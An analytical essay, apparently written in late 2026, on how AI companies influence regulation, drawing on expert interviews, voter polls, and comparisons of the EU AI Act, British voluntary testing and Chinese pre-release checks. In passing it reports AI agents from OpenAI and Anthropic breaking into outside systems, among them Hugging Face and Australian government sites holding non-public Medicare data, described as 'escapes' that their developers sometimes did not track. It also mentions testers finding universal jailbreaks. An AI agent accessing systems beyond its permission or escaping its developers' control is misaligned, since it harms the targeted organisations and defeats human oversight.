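Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, using 17 interviews that Kevin Wei held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy specialists. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

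Wei showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or lending it computing power |
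| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of what a model was trained on |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for sympathetic candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of a standards body |

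The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, but they don't measure how much the channel changed policy. Wei's list may also have increased some counts by prompting experts to discuss channels, such as academic capture, that they would not have brought up themselves.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried about weak or absent rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. An economist said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Even a small group of specialists would therefore struggle to agree on a definition of the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss require.

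Events since 2024 have made part of the ranking out of date. Donations ranked near the bottom, though one expert mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would back candidates who shared its views. The firm's founders later helped fund Leading the Future. No one thought companies were then trying to shape which institutions would regulate them. By 2026, some were setting up their own standards body and lobbying Congress to override the states.

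Later events lend more support to the experts' main worry, agenda-setting. Some experts feared that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. California later built SB 53 around companies' own safety frameworks, though Newsom's earlier veto may explain that choice.

One researcher called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it. In September 2026, the heads of the largest companies publicly disagreed about slowing down, so officials had no consensus to defer to.

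Wei and colleagues suggest preliminary remedies. They would build technical expertise in government, partly by fully funding the institute that houses the federal testing centre, and pay for academic research and computing with money independent of industry. They would also tighten the limits on officials taking industry jobs, require more disclosure of lobbying, and consult civil society groups before anyone drafts a bill.

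Several of these remedies have drawbacks. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and consultation takes time. The former congressional staffer said that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation, which could be good or bad. Many of the experts saw no workable remedy for officials' admiration of technology executives. The turmoil at the federal testing centre suggests that the government has since moved away from building expertise.

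### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI and world politics in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by then. Nonstate actors are organisations other than governments, such as companies, charities and armed groups. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and regulatory capture was among the respondents' top concerns.

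These answers don't mean that the experts expected companies to overpower governments. A company could be the most powerful nonstate actor in the world and still have to take a model offline when it gets a letter from the commerce secretary. Companies could also gain leverage and still lose a dispute with a government.

The experts were much more divided over who would be able to build frontier AI. Of those asked, 46% expected the ability to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents must have expected both that frontier AI would spread widely and that today's type of AI company would remain the most powerful nonstate actor. These views are compatible if the companies' power rests on something other than exclusive technology, such as money or customers.

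Brandt and Segal think power is already shifting, and point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. This is evidence that the executives had access to the leaders, but not that they changed anything the leaders decided.

Only 5% of the experts expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The Hugging Face break-in was a modest test of that idea. By November, the federal government had responded with a voluntary accord, a task force and inquiries, but no new safety law.

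### Who voters want in charge

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters could choose between standards led by the government and standards led by companies. A week later, for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should win a safety dispute between the government and companies. Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, and in May 2026 it asked how much responsibility each body should have.

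| Poll and question | Government | Companies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute: who should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% not sure |
| Verasight: who should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% | 35% not sure |
| Verasight: whom people trust more to judge a model's safety | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | 56% not familiar enough |
| Fox News, December: who should oversee AI | States 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% | 28% | About 10% want no regulation |
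| Fox News, May: who should have "a great deal of responsibility" | Federal 51%, states 39% | 54% | Voters rated each one separately |

Voters agree much more on wanting government in charge than on which part of government it should be. In the December Fox News poll, the industry got more support than any other single answer, but the poll split government into the states, Congress and the president. Those three together got 61%, almost exactly the share that chose government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

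The May result has a different explanation. People can think that a company has a great deal of responsibility for its product, as they expect carmakers to build safe brakes, without wanting it to make the rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans told pollsters that companies and the government should manage AI together. Respondents can't express that preference in polls that make them choose between the two.

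Verasight asked who should have the final say, in wording that slightly favoured companies. The answer supporting the government was "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree." The answer supporting companies included a reason, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", but only 15% chose it. Republicans and Democrats supported the government almost equally, at 52% and 53%.

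Verasight asked respondents "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" in a question that named Anthropic. It ran the survey six days after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline, so the question was probably about that dispute. More than half of the respondents did not know enough to answer. Respondents had general views about who should decide, but most had not followed this case of the government deciding.

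Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll in which 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies "have too much influence over AI policy". These answers show that voters are suspicious of the companies, but few voters can know how much influence the companies have.

### Who paid for the polls

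Demand Progress commissioned that last poll while campaigning against the federal override of state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute argues for stricter oversight and wrote its own questions. When it asked people to choose between safety standards and no regulation, they chose standards by 78% to 8%. The option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option for no regulation put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, so few people would choose no regulation after reading both.

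The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join. In 2023 it commissioned the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This is reassuring about the sample, but any bias in the wording of the questions would also have affected YouGov's results.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that Verasight paid for the survey itself. The company sells polling and gains from publicity, but it has no obvious stake in who regulates AI. Anthropic does have a stake, and its own survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result reflects poorly on the industry, but it is useful to Anthropic because the company has asked for regulation.

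News organisations and universities that don't campaign on AI have found similar majorities. In October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted this, a gap of 21 points. The AI Policy Institute's June survey had found a gap of six points on government-led standards and called partisan differences negligible. Georgia may be unusual. Some Republicans may also have followed Trump, who had spent September arguing against limits on AI.

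### Wanting a referee without trusting it

Many of the people who want the government in charge of AI doubt that it can regulate it well. In January, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures trust in institutions to use AI responsibly by subtracting the share of people who distrust each one from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28.

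This can be consistent with Verasight's finding that people trust the government more than Anthropic to judge a model, because someone can distrust officials with a powerful tool and still want them to check a company that profits from selling it. Distrust of officials could still weaken support for a particular law, especially if opponents can make the debate about the agency that would enforce it.

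Survey experiments show how much answers depend on the alternatives offered and the messenger. The AI Policy Institute asked about banning local data centres, describing the ban in the same words each time but changing the alternative. Support was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative came with safety rules, though either figure could have been published as public support for a ban.

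Verasight told half of its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. More strikingly, about two-thirds of Americans supported the proposal, which is nowhere near becoming law, though respondents gave up nothing by saying yes.

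In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories and expert information were about equally effective at getting legislators to look at further material, so an AI company's technical knowledge may be less of an advantage in getting their attention than the interviews suggest. The experiment did not measure how legislators voted.

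### Why popular rules may not pass

A legislator cares about how many votes a position will gain or lose, which can differ greatly from how many people agree with it. Suppose 650 of a district's 1,000 voters want compulsory reviews of new models and 220 oppose them, the same proportions as in the AI Policy Institute's poll. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs reviews gains 13 votes and loses 22. These switching rates are invented, and supporters may care more than opponents, but the polls on who should decide don't measure how many people would switch their vote.

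Voters who want stricter AI rules also need to see a difference between the candidates on AI, or they will vote on other issues. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November exit polls, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. Opposing a data centre because it is noisy and uses a lot of water is different from having a view on who should approve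 frontier models, although people who think AI does more harm than good tend to dislike data centres.

Political scientists disagree about whether ordinary voters influence federal policy at all. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, and compared the results with the views of middle-income Americans, the views of people richer than 90% of Americans, and the positions of major interest groups.

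Gilens and Page found that support among people on middle incomes made almost no difference to whether a proposed policy change passed, once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Changes passed about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured them, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

Critics think Gilens and Page understate the influence of people on middle incomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued from simulations that Gilens and Page's statistical model greatly underestimates the middle's influence. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want, but think this is usually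 because the affluent want it too, which under the counterfactual test would be luck rather than influence.

It therefore matters whether rich and middle-income Americans want different rules for AI, and there is a hint that they might. In Morning Consult's survey, AI companies had a net trust rating of +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. But people who trust AI companies may still want someone to inspect their models. Interest groups are also divided on AI, so Gilens and Page's results don't clearly predict who will win.

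In their data, even changes that 80% of the public favoured passed only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes it easy to block new laws. In Verasight's survey, 81% of respondents wanted the federal government to have the power to stop the release of a risky AI system. No such law exists, but popular proposals often fail, so this gap between opinion and policy doesn't by itself show that AI companies caused it.

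Most voters got what they wanted on state AI laws because Congress did not act. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The difficulty of passing laws has blocked both the compulsory reviews that voters want and the preemption of state laws that most large technology companies want.

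Voters had more direct control where they could vote on AI infrastructure. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls local measures on data centres the closest AI came to being on the ballot. Restrictions won in the vast majority of cases, though 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some were zoning or approval rules rather than bans. A company that loses such a vote can build elsewhere. A statewide initiative on AI safety would be harder to avoid, and California's 2018 privacy law shows that even the threat of an initiative can make legislators act.

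## How the balance differs in the European Union, Britain and China

Evidence from the United States alone can't show how much American institutions matter, because every case involves the same Congress, courts and presidency. Other governments deal with AI companies, often the same ones, under different rules.

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on the most capable models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | No | Yes, for services open to the public, and mainly about content |
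| Can officials stop a release? | They can restrict a model if they find a serious problem | Not under any AI law | Yes, by refusing to register the service |
| Home of most of the companies involved | United States | United States | China |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU agreed its AI Act in 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 55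 requires them to assess and reduce these risks, record their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the office can increase pressure on a company.

1. It sends a binding request for information, with a deadline.
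2. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can order the company to fix a problem.
4. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or misleading the AI Office. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Procedural rules in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, require developers to give the Commission's evaluators technical access to a model.

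Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the AI Office has few people to check them. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe, put the office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

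### Who pressed for weaker European rules

During the negotiations over the Act, France proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, but 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). In between, ChatGPT came out and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral".

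Mistral had far less money than Google or Microsoft, but France hoped it would compete with them. Lindblom's theory predicts that a government will protect such a company even if nobody lobbies for it. O's connections are another possible explanation, and Macron may also have changed his mind after seeing how fast the technology was growing. The three governments still lost the main argument, because the final Act put binding duties on general-purpose models.

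Companies had another chance to shape the details in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers sign to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and model developers attended workshops with them. This gave the companies access, but their attendance doesn't show which clauses the experts changed for them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta did not sign, although the law still applies to it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it objected mainly to the chapters on transparency and copyright. Any influence the companies had on the text did not produce a version that suited them all.

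In 2026 the EU passed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and its rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June 2025, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for one the following month. Kraus reports that the Trump administration also lobbied against putting the Act into practice. Because they all wanted similar things, nobody can say how much any one of them influenced the decision.

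The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of the most capable models. A different concession may matter more for them. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people to hold AI providers responsible for harm. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this has left gaps, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

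### The AI Act's first test

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

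On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that they had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies can report only what they know, and she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the two sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

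The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers a company's internal tests, because it exempts research before a model reaches the market. Benifei and his colleagues think this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected during development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says officials can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the break-ins could also be treated as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly. If Benifei is right, the Act may not cover the research model mainly responsible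 for the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

American pressure could also make the Commission hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years.

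The Commission's strongest penalty, restricting a model, would also hurt Europeans by cutting off their access to it. They suffered a similar loss in June, when Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline under an American order. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said the episode showed how vulnerable countries are without advanced models. Fines are the more believable threat because they don't take a model away from Europeans.

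### How Britain got access without a law

In 2023, Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. Developers let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The companies get expert testing and take little risk, since the institute has no power to block a release.

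For a time, this arrangement gave Britain better access than the EU had. In May 2026, the institute was the only European authority that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, though OpenAI had offered it a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The comparison shows that technical skill and good relations can get officials further than a law they can't yet enforce. It doesn't show that voluntary agreements work better than an enforceable law, because the Commission's power to demand access had not yet taken effect.

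The institute spends much of its time looking for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute still found a weakness in every system it tested. The government credits its work with the companies for the improvement, but the companies also had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

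Better evidence comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described changing safeguards after the institute's testers found ways around them. The fixes addressed what the testers had found, so the institute probably had some influence, at least over how soon the companies made the changes. But it can't make a company act on a finding.

Britain also cannot count on continued access to new models. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration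 had blocked access. By 12 October the institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The EU had a similar problem despite its law. The bloc took months to test Mythos after the American export controls, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A British law could punish a company for refusing access, but it could not lift an order from Washington, so the company might have to disobey one of the two governments.

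### Parliament asks for a regulator

British MPs have proposed a much stronger system. In November 2026, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists proposed powers to pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that developers used different thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them.

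A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and would ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by a system's ability to subvert or disable human authorities and so seriously damage British security. Individual MPs' bills rarely become law, and Sobel's lacks government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

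The British government has offered less. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it would "legislate wherever necessary" and would consider incident reporting through an existing cybersecurity bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans had no timetable and did not oblige developers to do anything. Any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals or power companies.

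A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, without needing the approval of a separately elected president or a 60-vote majority in a second chamber. Labour promised AI legislation but had not produced a comprehensive bill by late 2026. Veto points like those behind the American deadlock therefore can't be the only reason a country lacks a frontier AI law, and the government also has to want one enough to spend time on it.

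### What China checks before release

Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion, and to register them with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the requirement works much like a licence.

A technical standard issued in 2024 requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer.

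These tests control what a model says to the public, including whether it refuses forbidden political questions. They wouldn't reveal whether it can find unknown software flaws, escape from a company's network or could break into another company's computers during training. Chinese guidance published in 2025 discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it doesn't bind companies the way registration does. Chinese officials have more authority over releases than American ones, but they have mostly used it for purposes other than preventing these dangers.

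Chinese companies responded quickly to the rules on human-like services, which the regulator issued in April 2026 to take effect on 15 July. Companies must warn users against excessive use and intervene when they detect addiction. They must not train models on sensitive conversations or encourage dependence that damages users' relationships. Before the deadline, the biggest chatbot providers announced that they would remove features for creating AI companions. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports such announcements by ByteDance and Alibaba. The dates below come from The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

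| Company and chatbot | Planned or actual removal |
|---|---|
| Tencent's Yuanbao | June 2026 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 10 July, with further features on 15 July |
| ByteDance's Doubao | 15 July |

This is unusually good evidence that a law changed what companies did. Three competitors dropped a popular kind of feature within weeks of each other, just before a legal deadline. Public worry about AI companions could explain why they dropped it, but not why they all did so then. ByteDance did stay in the business, since its Doubao notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. The harm was also emotional dependence, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would delay its most capable model because of a catastrophic risk.

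### Governments that don't host the companies

In Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents reached at least five federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

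A parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches. He also said the company now notified victims before it fully understood a breach. It had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

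OpenAI sent that notice the week before the hearing, so the MPs' questions can't have caused it. Embarrassment is a more likely cause, since Australia's prime minister had revealed the Medicare breach less than two weeks before the hearing. Australia got faster warnings without a new law, but only after the slow warning had become a scandal.

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of tracing it to its own agents, while Australia waited weeks to hear from it. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may explain part of the difference. But the Hugging Face attack was already public, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry that it didn't have in Australia.

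The heads of the AI companies got a warmer reception at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and several others joined the leaders for a working lunch. Altman also met many heads of state individually, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *New global order* (2026). The report compares the executives to leaders of nation-states.

The comparison exaggerates the executives' power. Five days before the lunch, the US Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw its best models, and Amodei could not restore them for any of the leaders there. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI would "be governed by the laws of the United States". He also urged them not to leave decisions to companies like his, and proposed an international forum to set testing standards. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the US.

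Macron called regulation imperative and criticised the American restrictions, according to The Financial Express's *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending on a few providers, but neither leader had any say in whether Fable 5 became available again.

### Has binding law changed a safety decision?

In China, regulation has led to a safety decision, if the loss of companion features counts as one. In Europe, the AI Act has made companies hand over information they had not volunteered, but no known release, delay or pause of a frontier model can be traced to it. Its enforcement powers were only four months old in early December. The clearest case of officials stopping a frontier model remains the American order against Fable 5, which relied on export law rather than an AI safety law.

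Comparing countries can't show how much of the difference results from their institutions. China has a one-party state, domestic companies and a specific rule that was fairly easy to obey, and any of these could explain why companies complied so quickly. Comparisons that hold the company or the model constant, such as British and European access to Mythos, are more reliable, but there are very few.

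Companies can also withhold products. If a developer never launches a risky model in Europe, Europeans may avoid harm, but the developer could have held it back because of the AI Act, an American order or a shortage of computing power. The company might also threaten to leave in order to bargain for weaker rules.

The effect of a law that works well can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the AI Act makes a developer find and fix a dangerous flaw, and the company sells the corrected model everywhere. The model will be equally safe in Paris and Ohio, so comparing the two places would not reveal the law's effect. Researchers would need to know what the company planned to do before it took the Act into account. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they have changed their risk assessments since the summer, but it has not published their answers.
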